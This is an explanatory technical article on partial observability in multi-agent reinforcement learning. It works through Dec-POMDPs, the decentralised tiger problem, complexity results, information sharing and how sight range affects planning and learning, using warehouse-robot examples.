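# Partial observability in multi-agent learning: how limited local views affect coordination, prediction and stable learning

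## What does an agent with a local view know, and what is hidden from it?

In a multi-agent system, several decision-makers, such as robots, vehicles or programs, act in one environment and affect each other's results. Partial observability means that an agent's input does not reveal everything that matters for its decision. Most multi-agent systems have this property because sensors have limited reach, walls and shelves block the view, and messages take time and bandwidth. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) lists examples ranging from teams of Mars rovers to load balancing, where each agent observes only its own queue and those of its neighbours. Research on the problem draws on decision theory, which models choice under uncertainty, and on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents improve their behaviour by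 trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers in both fields use "sees", "knows" and "believes" to refer to the information that reaches an agent's decision rule, without implying that the agent has a mind.

### Two robots at a junction

Suppose a warehouse corridor runs from west to east and is wide enough for only one robot. Halfway along, it meets a side aisle at a junction. Robot 1 approaches from the west and robot 2 from the east. Each moves at most one cell per time step and sees three cells ahead. If one turns into the side aisle, the other can pass. If both drive on, they meet head-on and block the corridor. If both try to turn, they collide at the entrance to the aisle.

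Real warehouse floors have the same geometry. In *Late Autumn* (2026), language-model agents tuned a route planner for a single warehouse, where 470 of the 691 free cells lie in corridors one cell wide. A robot that stops there to pick up or drop a load blocks everyone behind it. *DeepFleet* (2025), from Amazon Robotics, which has a fleet of hundreds of thousands of robots, lists deadlocks, congestion and traffic waves among the effects that appear when hundreds of robots share a floor.

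Suppose robot 1 is two cells short of the junction and the three cells ahead of it are empty. Robot 2 may be just out of view or still at the far end of the corridor, and a third robot may be standing in the side aisle. The other robots' positions are part of the state of the environment, and better sensors would reveal them.

Even with better sensors, robot 1 would not know what robot 2 has observed. If robot 1 learned that the side aisle is full, it still would not know whether robot 2 will try to turn into it, because that depends on whether robot 2 has driven past and seen the same thing. Even if robot 1 knew robot 2's whole history, it would not know the rule robot 2 uses to choose an action from that history, such as giving way to eastbound traffic or never giving way.

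Robot 2's action is a₂ = π₂(h₂), where π₂ is its policy, or decision rule, and h₂ is its history, the sequence of its own past observations and actions. State, history and policy are separate unknowns. A wider view helps with the state, messages can convey a history, and a traffic convention or joint training can settle the policy. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, add that agents usually choose at the same moment, so none can wait to see what the others do.

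### From one decision-maker to a team

The basic model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a) that scores each step. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. An agent in an MDP observes the state itself, so it needs no memory. In the warehouses *DeepFleet* describes, the state includes each robot's position, heading, goal and load, and the actions are driving forward, rotating, loading, unloading and waiting.

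In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent cannot observe the state directly. The model adds a set of possible observations and an observation function O(o | a, s′), which gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. Oliehoek and colleagues distinguish noisy sensors, which sometimes give a wrong reading, from limited sensors, which give the same reading in different states. If those states call for different actions, the agent faces a problem called perceptual aliasing. Robot 1 has this problem because an empty corridor and a corridor with robot 2 in the fourth cell look identical to it.

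The observation function can also include sight range. *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds the range d as an argument, so the same state gives a smaller or larger observation as d changes. Real sensors also differ in the shape of the area they cover. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) contrasts a lidar, a laser scanner that covers the full circle around a robot, with a camera that covers a cone in front of it.

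Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, extended the POMDP to teams. Their decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, is the standard model of a team with one shared reward whose members each act on a private history. In a common notation it is a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩:

- I is the set of agents.
- S is the set of states, with a probability distribution b₀ over the starting state.
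- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. One action from each agent makes a joint action **a**.
- T(s′ | s, **a**) is the transition function, which now depends on what everyone does.
- R(s, **a**) is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive.
- O(**o** | **a**, s′) is the probability that the agents receive the joint observation **o**, of which agent i gets only its own part oᵢ.
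- H is the horizon, the number of steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Most problems use one or the other.

A solution is a joint policy, one local policy πᵢ per agent, that maximizes the expected total reward. Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best joint policy is far harder than finding the best policy for a single agent. With only one agent, the model is a POMDP. If the agents have their own rewards instead of a common one, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game, in which "best joint policy" no longer has a clear meaning.

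Teams also differ in how much of the state their pooled observations would reveal. When each agent's own observation identifies the state, only the other agents' choices are hidden, and the problem reduces to a multi-agent MDP. When only the pooled observations identify the state, as in a sensor network whose nodes together cover an area, the model is a decentralised MDP. In a general Dec-POMDP, even the pooled observations may not identify the state. For example, Robots 1 and 2 could exchange everything they have seen and still not know about a stalled robot that neither has passed.

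### Histories and beliefs

Because one observation contains little information, an agent does better to use its history, hᵢ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ). The number of possible histories grows quickly with each step. An agent with four actions and ten possible observations has 40⁵, about 100 million, possible histories after five steps.

A single agent can escape this growth. It can replace its history with a belief, b(s) = P(s | h), a probability for each possible state given everything so far. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

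b′(s′) ∝ O(o | a, s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum gives the probability of each state the system could have moved to. The factor O then gives more weight to states that fit the new observation, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small example. An object is in one of two rooms with equal probability, and a sensor names the correct room 85 per cent of the time. One reading of "left" raises the belief in the left room from 0.5 to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. The agent can then discard the readings, because the belief already contains everything in them that could help it judge the state. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore call for the same behaviour.

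With a partner this stops working, because what happens to robot 1 also depends on a₂ = π₂(h₂), and robot 1 has never seen h₂. Even if it knows π₂, it needs a probability for each combination of state and partner history, P(s, h₂ | h₁). If it does not know π₂, it is uncertain about the partner's policy too, so *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) defines a team member's belief jointly over states and the other agents' policies. An agent could use T and O to compute one belief for the whole team if it had everyone's actions and observations, but no agent has those during execution.

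Another of Garrido-Merchán's examples shows how much the partner's information matters. A victim is behind one of two doors with equal probability, and two rescuers each get a private signal that is right 80 per cent of the time. They score 10 if both enter the victim's door, −10 if both enter the empty one, and a penalty if they split up. A rescuer whose signal points left believes "left" with probability 0.8, whatever the penalty is. Yet the best plan changes with it:

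| Penalty for splitting up | Both follow their signals | Both always enter one fixed door |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5.36 | 0 |
| −20 | −0.4 | 0 |

Under the heavy penalty, the team does best to ignore its signals because the two signals agree only 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). This figure is the chance that an agent's partner saw the same signal, not the chance that the signal is right about the victim. A planner who saw both signals would score 6.0 under either penalty.

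How far robot 1 has to reason depends on robot 2. If robot 2 follows a fixed rule that robot 1 knows, robot 1 faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, h₂). If robot 2 also chooses by working out what robot 1 has seen, robot 1 needs beliefs about robot 2's beliefs, and so on without end. According to Garrido-Merchán, no finite summary of the past is enough in general.

### Four ranges

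Papers on local views use several distances, and it is easy to take one for another. At the junction they come apart as follows.

| Range | What it limits | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Sight range | which agents one agent can observe | three cells ahead |
| Dependence in movement | which agents can change where it ends up | one cell: a robot physically blocks only its neighbour |
| Dependence in reward | which agents can change the reward | two cells, if the warehouse fines close passes |
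| Communication range | which agents it can exchange messages with | none without a radio; perhaps the whole floor with one |

*Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP* (DeWeese and Qu, 2024) uses separate distances for reward and sight. Agents earn joint rewards or penalties only within a distance R of each other, can observe and coordinate within a larger distance V, and move at most one unit per step. Their movement is independent, so two robots that collide are penalized but neither stops the other. *Thinking Beyond Visibility* (DeWeese and Qu, 2025) relaxes that assumption so that a collision can halt a robot, which is closer to what happens in a corridor.

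If agents can see V cells away and affect each other's reward only within R cells, two agents that are out of each other's sight cannot affect each other's reward for at least ⌊(V − R)/2⌋ steps, because they approach each other by at most two cells per step (the brackets mean "round down"). With a sight range of three cells and penalties only for contact between neighbouring cells, R = 1 and the two robots have one guaranteed safe step. If passing within two cells is also penalised, R = 2 and they have no guaranteed safe step.

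The agents that an agent can communicate with may differ from those it can see. In both of DeWeese and Qu's models, messages travel along chains, so two agents that cannot see each other can still coordinate through a third between them. The drones in *Graph Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Aided by Transformers for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2025) see everything within a fixed radius but exchange messages only with the k nearest drones, whatever the distance. A drone in a crowd may therefore see others it cannot message, while an isolated drone may exchange messages with others outside its view. Depending on the paper, an agent's neighbourhood is the set of agents within either its sight or its communication range at a given step.

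### Learning to act on a local view

So far we have assumed a known model, so that a plan can be computed from T, R and O. Reinforcement learning needs no such model. The agent acts, the environment returns a new observation and a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions with good results become more likely. Rewards can be rare. In the Multi-Robot Warehouse, a simulated grid world described in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), a robot sees only a 3 × 3 patch of floor and earns no reward until it has delivered a requested shelf.

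Most methods connect early actions with late rewards by learning a value function, which gives the total discounted reward to expect from a situation. Garrido-Merchán computes one for a corridor of three cells in which each step forward succeeds with probability 0.8, entering the last cell earns 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From the middle cell the value solves V = 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.9 · V, which gives 0.976; one cell further back it is 0.857. Q-learning estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action and after every step moves the estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. When the state is hidden, the history replaces s. Other methods train both an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates values that are used to judge whether the actor's choices turned out better or worse than expected.

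Designers choose how much of the history a policy uses. A reactive policy uses only the current observation. A recurrent policy also carries a memory, usually the internal state of a neural network, which serves as a learned substitute for a belief. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) warns that reactive policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, though they do well when the past isn't useful. In the corridor, a reactive robot that backs away until its partner drops out of view has no record of the partner one step later, so it drives forward again. DeWeese and Qu's 2025 paper attributes a similar failure, "penalty jittering", to policies that keep no memory of agents that leave their view, and fixes many such cases by letting agents estimate where unseen partners are.

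The other choice is who gets which information, and when. A single controller could collect every observation and issue every command, but ten robots with four actions each have over a million joint actions, and the controller needs fast and reliable communication. In independent learning, at the opposite extreme, each agent runs a single-agent method and treats the others as part of its environment. This is simple and scales well, but the other agents are learning too, so each agent's environment keeps changing. In a popular variant called parameter sharing, similar agents train a single policy. This approach can cope with a changing number of agents (Cui, Tahir et al., 2022, *A Survey on Large-Population Systems and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*).

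Centralised training with decentralised execution lies between these, and Amato describes it as the most common approach. During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm may use any information, including the true state and the other agents' observations and actions. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history. The extra information often goes to a centralised critic, which receives more than a single agent's input and is not used after training. At the junction, such a critic could have access to the fact that robot 1 drove on while robot 2 stood in the fourth cell, and give the move a lower value. Robot 1's own input is the same whether or not the fourth cell is empty, so the lower value can only change how it acts in every case where it detects three empty cells ahead.

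## How hard is coordination when no agent sees the whole state?

Even if the designers of a team know its transition, reward and observation functions exactly and can plan for as long as they like before the agents start, they must still choose an action for every history each agent might have. A standard test problem with two agents and two doors shows why this is hard and is small enough to work through by hand.

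### Two agents and a tiger

In the decentralised tiger problem, which Nair and colleagues introduced in 2003, two agents stand in a hallway with two doors. A tiger is behind one door and a treasure behind the other, with equal probability. At each step, each agent opens the left door, opens the right door or listens. If both listen, each one independently hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. The agents cannot communicate or observe each other's actions. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) gives the team's rewards:

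| What the two agents do | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | +20 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | +9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

After hearing one sound, an agent believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the side the sound came from. If it could count on its partner to open the same door, the expected reward for opening the other side's door would be 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5. But if each agent acts on its own sound, they open different doors 25.5 per cent of the time, and the average reward is −12.2. Listening again lowers the reward by only 2.

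Suppose an agent now hears the tiger on the left for a second time. Its belief that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.97, but the probability that its partner has also heard "left" twice is only 0.70. The partner has heard one sound from each side with probability 0.26, and "right" twice with probability 0.04. Even if the agents planned together and know each other's policies perfectly, neither knows the other's history.

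*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through a policy in which each agent listens twice and then opens the door more likely to hide the treasure, choosing at random if its two sounds conflict. Each agent then opens the treasure door with probability 0.85 (0.7225 + ½ × 0.255), the same as after one sound, so the second listen gains nothing. The agents do better if each opens a door only when its two sounds agree and otherwise listens again. The chance that they open different doors falls to 3.3 per cent, and the total reward over three steps averages 5.19, compared with −6 for listening throughout.

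With only two steps, the pair's best strategy is to listen twice, for a total reward of −4. If the agents could share what they heard in the first step, they could open a door when the sounds agreed and listen again when they conflicted, for an average total of 10.8.

Opening a door also places the tiger behind a random door again, and Oliehoek and colleagues note that the agents observe neither the reward nor the tiger's attack. Suppose an agent has heard one sound from each side and listens a third time, while its partner follows the policy that earns 5.19. The partner opens a door at that moment with probability 0.745. If it does, the third sound is random, and the tiger may have moved since the first two. The agent's belief about the tiger should therefore depend on its partner's policy.

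Agents that learn the task can settle on a joint policy that scores much lower than 5.19. In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents trained with a centralised critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door at the first step. Their policies kept changing during training, so they rarely opened the correct door together, and agreeing on a door at least avoided the −100 for opening different ones. Opening an agreed door scores −15 on average, or −45 over three steps. This joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can do better by changing its policy alone. If one always opens the left door, the other gets −100 for opening the right door and −46 on average for listening.

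### Counting the policies

A deterministic policy assigns one action to each sequence of sounds an agent might hear. Oliehoek and colleagues proved that when the horizon is finite, at least one optimal joint policy is deterministic, so a planner can ignore policies that randomise. At horizon 3, an agent's policy must specify one action before any sound, two for the possible situations after the first sound and four for those after the second, or seven in total. With three actions to choose from, each agent has 3⁷ possible policies, so two agents have (3⁷)² joint policies.

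| Horizon | Situations per agent | Policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 31 | about 6.2 × 10¹⁴ | about 3.8 × 10²⁹ |

A computer that scored a million joint policies per second would take five seconds to score them all for horizon 3 and six and a half years for horizon 4. In general, an agent has |A|^((|O|ʰ − 1)/(|O| − 1)) policies, where |A| and |O| are its numbers of actions and observations and h is the horizon. This number grows doubly exponentially with the horizon because the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of histories. The number of states matters much less, since the time to score one joint policy grows only in proportion to it.

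Good planners skip most of this list. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues, 2014) merges histories that a planner can treat alike without making its plan worse. In the tiger problem, for example, a listening agent has the same beliefs about the tiger and its partner whether it hears "left, then right" or "right, then left". On many test problems, the paper's planner handled much longer horizons than doubly exponential growth would suggest.

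### What the worst case looks like

Bernstein and colleagues studied the problem of deciding whether a Dec-POMDP (the shared-reward team model) has a joint policy with an expected total reward of at least a given threshold K. They proved that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents when the horizon is shorter than the number of states.

NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check in exponential time, given the right hint, which may itself be exponentially long. Here the hint is a joint policy written out as a table. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently converted to it, so none is harder. The same question can be solved in polynomial time for an MDP. For a POMDP it is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

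P and NEXP are provably different, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP. Most complexity theorists believe that NEXP also differs from EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. If so, solving Dec-POMDPs takes more than exponential time in the worst case. Approximation does not help in general, because finding a joint policy guaranteed to come within a fixed distance of the best total reward is also NEXP-complete. With an unlimited horizon the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm answers correctly in every case.

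The proof starts from a puzzle about covering an n × n board with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. The puzzle's description gives n in binary, so 20 digits are enough for a board with about 10¹² squares. Bernstein and colleagues turned every such puzzle into a task for two agents. Each agent receives the address of a random square, one bit per step, and must then name a tile for it. The team loses reward if the agents name different tiles for the same square or mismatched tiles for neighbouring squares. Neither agent knows the other's square, so they can be sure of avoiding losses only if both answer from the same correct tiling of the whole board. Finding the best joint policy therefore means solving the puzzle.

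This task is a decentralised MDP, in which the agents' pooled observations always reveal the state. It is still hard because the state holds only one bit of each address, which the environment uses to check that an agent later repeats its address correctly, and some information about how the two squares lie relative to each other. The rest of an address exists only in the history of the agent that received it, so even an agent that learned the full state when answering could not work out its partner's square.

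### Planning with what everyone knows

Many teams share some information during the task, such as a broadcast signal or a log that arrives late. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, showed how to use this shared information. In their smallest example, two agents each have a binary action and a private binary signal, and both receive a common binary signal. A strategy assigns an action to each of the four signal combinations an agent can see, so each agent has 2⁴ = 16 strategies and the pair has 16² = 256.

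Suppose a coordinator receives only the common signal. For each value of that signal, it gives each agent a *prescription*, a rule that turns the agent's private signal into an action. Each agent has four possible rules, which makes 16 pairs. The coordinator can choose the best pair separately for each value of the common signal, so it compares 16 + 16 = 32 options instead of 256. The best achievable result is the same, because any pair of strategies is equivalent to some choice of prescriptions. The agents don't need an actual coordinator, because its choices depend only on common information and every agent can calculate the same prescriptions.

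Over several steps, the coordinator's task is a POMDP with a single decision-maker. Its hidden state combines the environment's state with all the agents' private information, its actions are sets of prescriptions, and its observations are whatever the agents have just shared. In the tiger problem, if each agent learns its partner's sounds and actions one step late, only the newest sound is private, so each agent has 3² = 9 possible prescriptions per step and the pair has 81. By the third step, both agents know both first sounds. If those two sounds agree, the best prescription is to open the door opposite the one they point to, whatever the newest sound was. If they conflict, both agents listen again. This delayed sharing raises the average total reward from 5.19 to 8.8.

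The method also works for teams that share nothing, but the saving then disappears because a prescription must cover every private history. At the fourth step of the tiger problem, each agent has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible prescriptions. Garrido-Merchán describes a related exact conversion that turns a Dec-POMDP into an MDP whose states, called occupancy states, are probability distributions over the environment's states and the agents' joint histories. Computing the next occupancy state requires the transition and observation functions, so the conversion helps planners but not agents that must learn without a model.

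### Why informative sensors are not enough

Common information replaces a team problem with a POMDP, which may itself be intractable. For single agents, researchers have found an escape in a condition on the sensors, γ-observability. It requires that for any two beliefs b and b′ over states,

‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁,

where O is the table of observation probabilities and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute differences. In words, beliefs that differ must lead to noticeably different predictions of what the agent will observe. A sensor that is right 85 per cent of the time between two options is equivalent to one that reports the truth 70 per cent of the time and otherwise flips a coin, so it has γ = 0.7. When γ is well above zero, new observations correct old errors and a short memory works almost as well as the full history. Planning then takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial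 but much more slowly than an exponential.

The condition does not carry over directly to teams. In a decentralised MDP, the pooled observations have γ = 1, the best possible value, but finding the best joint policy is still NEXP-hard. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) explain in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* that agents with different local observations may form inconsistent beliefs. An agent can use its recent observations to correct its belief about the state and still not know what its partner observed earlier, which may still affect the partner's actions.

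Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, identify another obstacle, which the reshuffled tiger illustrates. An agent's beliefs about the state and about the other agents' information may depend on the policies everyone used earlier. A planner normally works backwards from the last step, but here the beliefs at that step depend on choices the planner has not yet made.

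Liu and Zhang proved that neither information sharing nor γ-observability of the pooled observations is enough on its own to avoid PSPACE-hardness, even if the agents cooperate and need only an approximate Nash equilibrium. When both conditions hold, they obtained quasi-polynomial algorithms for planning and learning. Their results cover several ways of sharing, including full sharing, sharing with a one-step delay, and sharing in which one agent's observations arrive immediately and the other's arrive late. One of their examples is cars from the same fleet that report road conditions to each other with a delay.

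The running time has the form (AO)^(C γ⁻⁴ log(SHO/γε)), where S, A and O are the numbers of states, joint actions and joint observations, H is the horizon, ε is the permitted error and C is a constant. Poor sensors greatly increase the running time, because the factor γ⁻⁴ in the exponent is about 4 for γ = 0.7 and 10,000 for γ = 0.1. Extra agents increase it too, because the numbers of joint actions and joint observations grow exponentially with team size.

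These algorithms guarantee an equilibrium, but not the best joint policy. The −45 policy in the tiger problem, for example, is an equilibrium. To find the best joint policy, the planner must choose all prescriptions together at each step, which Liu and Zhang showed is NP-hard even for two agents. This choice becomes tractable with more structure, for example when one agent's private information always includes the other's.

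### Learning without sharing anything

Jordan and Kamgarpour did without communication by restricting how the agents affect each other. Their guarantee rests on five assumptions:

- **Decoupled dynamics.** Each agent has its own local state, which changes only with its own actions, and its observations depend only on that local state. The agents affect each other only through rewards.
- **Potential structure.** A single function φ tracks everyone's incentives. When one agent changes its own local state or action, its reward changes by exactly as much as φ does. A shared team reward satisfies this.
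- **Filter stability.** Each new action and observation shrinks the difference between any two beliefs to at most 1 − ρ of its previous size.
- **Minimum observation probability.** Every observation has a probability of at least β in every local state.
- **Coverage.** During learning, the agents often enough reach the recent histories that a best response would reach. A constant κ measures how far they fall short.

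Decoupling removes the problem of inconsistent beliefs. An agent's own history contains everything the team could know about its local state, and its partners matter only through their average effect on its reward. While the partners' policies stay fixed, the agent faces an approximate MDP in which each state consists of its last m observations and the actions between them.

Each agent plays a batch of episodes with a fixed policy and some random exploration. From its own record, it estimates how windows follow one another and what rewards they bring, then calculates action values backwards from the last step. Finally, it moves its policy a small step towards the best actions, because large simultaneous steps by all the agents could make their policies cycle.

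With high probability, one of the resulting joint policies is an approximate Nash equilibrium. The number of samples is at most of the order (κNHAO/(βε))^(O(ρ⁻¹ log(A/(βε)))), where N is the number of agents and A and O now count the actions and observations of a single agent. Since N appears only in the base, this bound grows polynomially with the number of agents for a given accuracy.

Cutting histories to m steps changes an agent's expected total reward by at most 4H²(1 − ρ)^(m−1). For a ten-step task (H = 10) with rewards between 0 and 1 and a window of five steps (m = 5), that is 0.04 if ρ = 0.9. If ρ = 0.5, it is 25, which is more than the largest possible total, so the bound is uninformative. Even with four actions, a window of five steps and β = ε = 0.1, the theorem requires more than 10²⁹ episodes per policy update. Jordan and Kamgarpour did observe convergence in simulations of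 a shared radio channel and a small cooperative grid world.

The assumptions also exclude many teams. According to Jordan and Kamgarpour, filter stability requires local states that mix quickly and observations that are noisy enough, whereas γ-observability requires informative observations. The tiger problem violates decoupling because both agents listen to the same tiger and either can cause it to move. The two robots in the warehouse corridor violate it when one blocks the other. They would violate it even if they could pass through each other, because what a robot sees three cells ahead depends on where the other robot is. DeWeese and Qu's 2024 model lets agents observe each other, but is tractable because they affect each other's rewards only within a limited distance.

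## How far does an agent need to see?

A longer sight range cannot lower the best reward available to a planner with a correct model, because an agent's policy can always ignore what lies beyond the old range. A planner therefore only needs to know how much reward the team loses when the range is short. But agents that learn from experience get less reward in some tasks when they see further.

### What a short view costs a planner

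DeWeese and Qu answered the planner's question for their 2024 model, in which the sight range V is longer than the dependence range R. Agents connected by a chain in which each can see the next form a group, share their states and act on a joint plan.

As in the junction example, agents in different groups cannot affect each other's reward for c = ⌊(V − R)/2⌋ steps. A group therefore loses nothing by planning the current step and the next c steps as if the other groups did not exist. Ignoring them can affect its reward only from step c + 1 onwards, when discounting has reduced rewards to at most γ^(c+1) of their original size.

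If r̃ is the largest reward or penalty the whole team can receive in one step, everything from step c + 1 onwards is worth at most γ^(c+1) r̃/(1 − γ). DeWeese and Qu used this to limit the loss of three policies, compared with a team whose members all see the full state:

- The Amalgam Policy gives each group the plan that would be optimal if its members were the only agents.
- The Cutoff Policy gives each group the plan that would be optimal if agents that lose sight of each other could never interact again.
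- The First Step Finite Horizon Optimal Policy plans only c steps ahead, takes the first action and plans again.

With R = 1, sight ranges of 3, 9 and 21 give c = 1, 4 and 10. The table shows the resulting losses in units of r̃, for a discount factor of 0.9.

| Policy | Loss | V = 3 | V = 9 | V = 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amalgam | at most 2γ^(c+1) r̃/(1 − γ)² | 162 | 118 | 62.8 |
| Cutoff | at most (2 − γ)γ^(c+1) r̃/(1 − γ)² | 89.1 | 65.0 | 34.5 |
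| First Step | at most 2γ^(c+1) r̃/(1 − γ) | 16.2 | 11.8 | 6.3 |
| Any policy, in the worst case | at least γ^(c+2) r̃/(2(1 − γ)) | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

With this discount factor, a team's total reward lies between −10 r̃ and 10 r̃, so no policy can do worse than the best one by more than 20 r̃. The Amalgam and Cutoff bounds are uninformative at all three ranges because they exceed 20 r̃, and the Amalgam bound drops below that only at V = 43. The First Step policy has the best guarantee, but with V = 9 it plans only four steps ahead, so a robot ten cells from its delivery point gains nothing in its plan by moving towards it.

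The last row comes from an example with two agents and R = 0, where the same three sight ranges give the same values of c. One agent must choose between two routes at the first step. The other is out of sight in one of two places, and its position determines which route is wrong. After a wrong choice, the agents eventually collide and incur a penalty of r̃ at every later step. Whatever probability the first agent gives to each route, it loses at least the amount in the table for one of the other agent's two starting positions. Memory cannot help, because the first agent must choose before it has any history. Two extra cells of sight reduce all the figures by 10 per cent, and halving them takes about 14 extra cells.

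Actual losses can be far smaller than the bounds. In one of DeWeese and Qu's simulations, two agents start 24 and 25 cells away on opposite sides of a target worth 100 to each, with a penalty of 500 if they come within 20 cells of each other. The best plan is for the nearer agent to go in while the other trails behind. The Amalgam Policy earned a discounted total of 6.74 at V = 25, because an agent had to backtrack when it noticed the other approaching. It earned 8.26 at V = 35 and the optimal 8.85 at V = 45. The loss at V = 25 was 2.11, while the bound is above 70,000.

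A short view reduced rewards more when agents benefited from staying together. In another simulation, with V = 2, two agents earned 20 per step while within one cell of each other, and each could collect a bonus of 120 by leaving the aisle. The optimal policy was to split up, collect both bonuses and meet again, for a total reward of 496.84. Under the Amalgam Policy, the agents split up but never rejoined because neither could see the other, and they earned 234.40. Under the Cutoff Policy, they stayed together and earned 400. When agents are penalized for being close instead, those with short views can get stuck moving back and forth.

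The guarantee depends on agents sharing their states within a group. In a corridor with a robot every three cells and V = 3, all the robots form one group, and the theorem assumes that each robot acts on the positions of all the others as well as its own. Without a radio, robot 1 might see robot 2 but not what robot 2 sees, and the theorem no longer applies. DeWeese and Qu left the case where agents act only on their own views to future work. Also, r̃ measures the whole team's reward, so it usually grows with the number of agents.

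A longer sight range also increases the computation needed for planning. DeWeese and Qu's 2025 paper shows that when n agents move on a grid of M cells, a group policy must cover at most nM((2(n − 1)V + 1)² + 1)^(n−1) situations, compared with Mⁿ states for a policy that covers every arrangement of all the agents. For three robots on a 100 × 100 grid, the limit is 8.7 × 10⁸ situations at V = 3, compared with 10¹² states. At V = 21 the limit exceeds 10¹², so it no longer ensures any saving. A designer who can choose the sight range therefore has to weigh the guarantee against computing time.

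*Exploiting Local Observations for Robust Robot Learning* (Zhao, Rantala et al., 2023) restates an older result by Qu, Wierman and Li about agents on a fixed network, such as traffic lights joined by roads. Each agent's next state depends on its own action and the states of its immediate neighbours, and its policy uses only its own state. Influence therefore travels one link per step, so a change more than κ links away takes more than κ steps to reach the agent. It alters the agent's expected total reward by at most γ^(κ+1) r̄/(1 − γ), where r̄ is the largest reward per step. In DeWeese and Qu's model, by contrast, two agents can approach each other by two units per step, which is why c is only half of V − R.

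### The sight range dilemma

Most of the learning experiments on this question use QMIX, a method that learns a value function for each agent. During training, a mixing network combines these values into one value for the team, using information the agents may not have.

Several studies use the Traffic Junction task. In the version in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (2016), up to ten cars cross a junction on a 14 × 14 grid and lose reward for collisions and delays. Each car sees the 3 × 3 cells around it and can exchange messages with the others. Communication helped more as the vision range shrank, so the missing information was useful. However, in *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained QMIX on the task with sight ranges of zero cells, one cell and the whole map, and the agents learned the best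 policies with a range of one. Their explanation is that nearby cars matter most and that irrelevant information about distant ones can confuse the agents and slow learning.

*Complementary Attention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) described the same trade-off in teams whose composition changes. Agents with a long sight range are distracted by trivial parts of the environment, and agents with a short one lose track of their teammates. This became known as the sight range dilemma. An earlier paper on such teams, *Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), gave a full view only to a "coach", a separate controller that sends each player a strategy. Players with partial views and a coach did as well as or better than players who all had a full view, and performance stayed high when the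 coach communicated as little as 13 per cent of the time. This comparison does not isolate sight range, because the coach also coordinated the players.

*Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests the range more directly. Its method, DSR, treats the choice of range as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Before episode e, DSR gives each candidate range d the score

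average return with d + 2 · √(log min(e, 5000) / N(d)),

where N(d) is the number of times it has used d, and both N(d) and the average cover only the last 5,000 episodes. All agents use the range with the highest score for that episode. The second term favours ranges that DSR has rarely tried. After 5,000 episodes, it adds 0.58 for a range used 100 times and 0.13 for one used 2,000 times. Because old episodes drop out of the average, a range that did badly early in training can win later, when the agents are more skilled.

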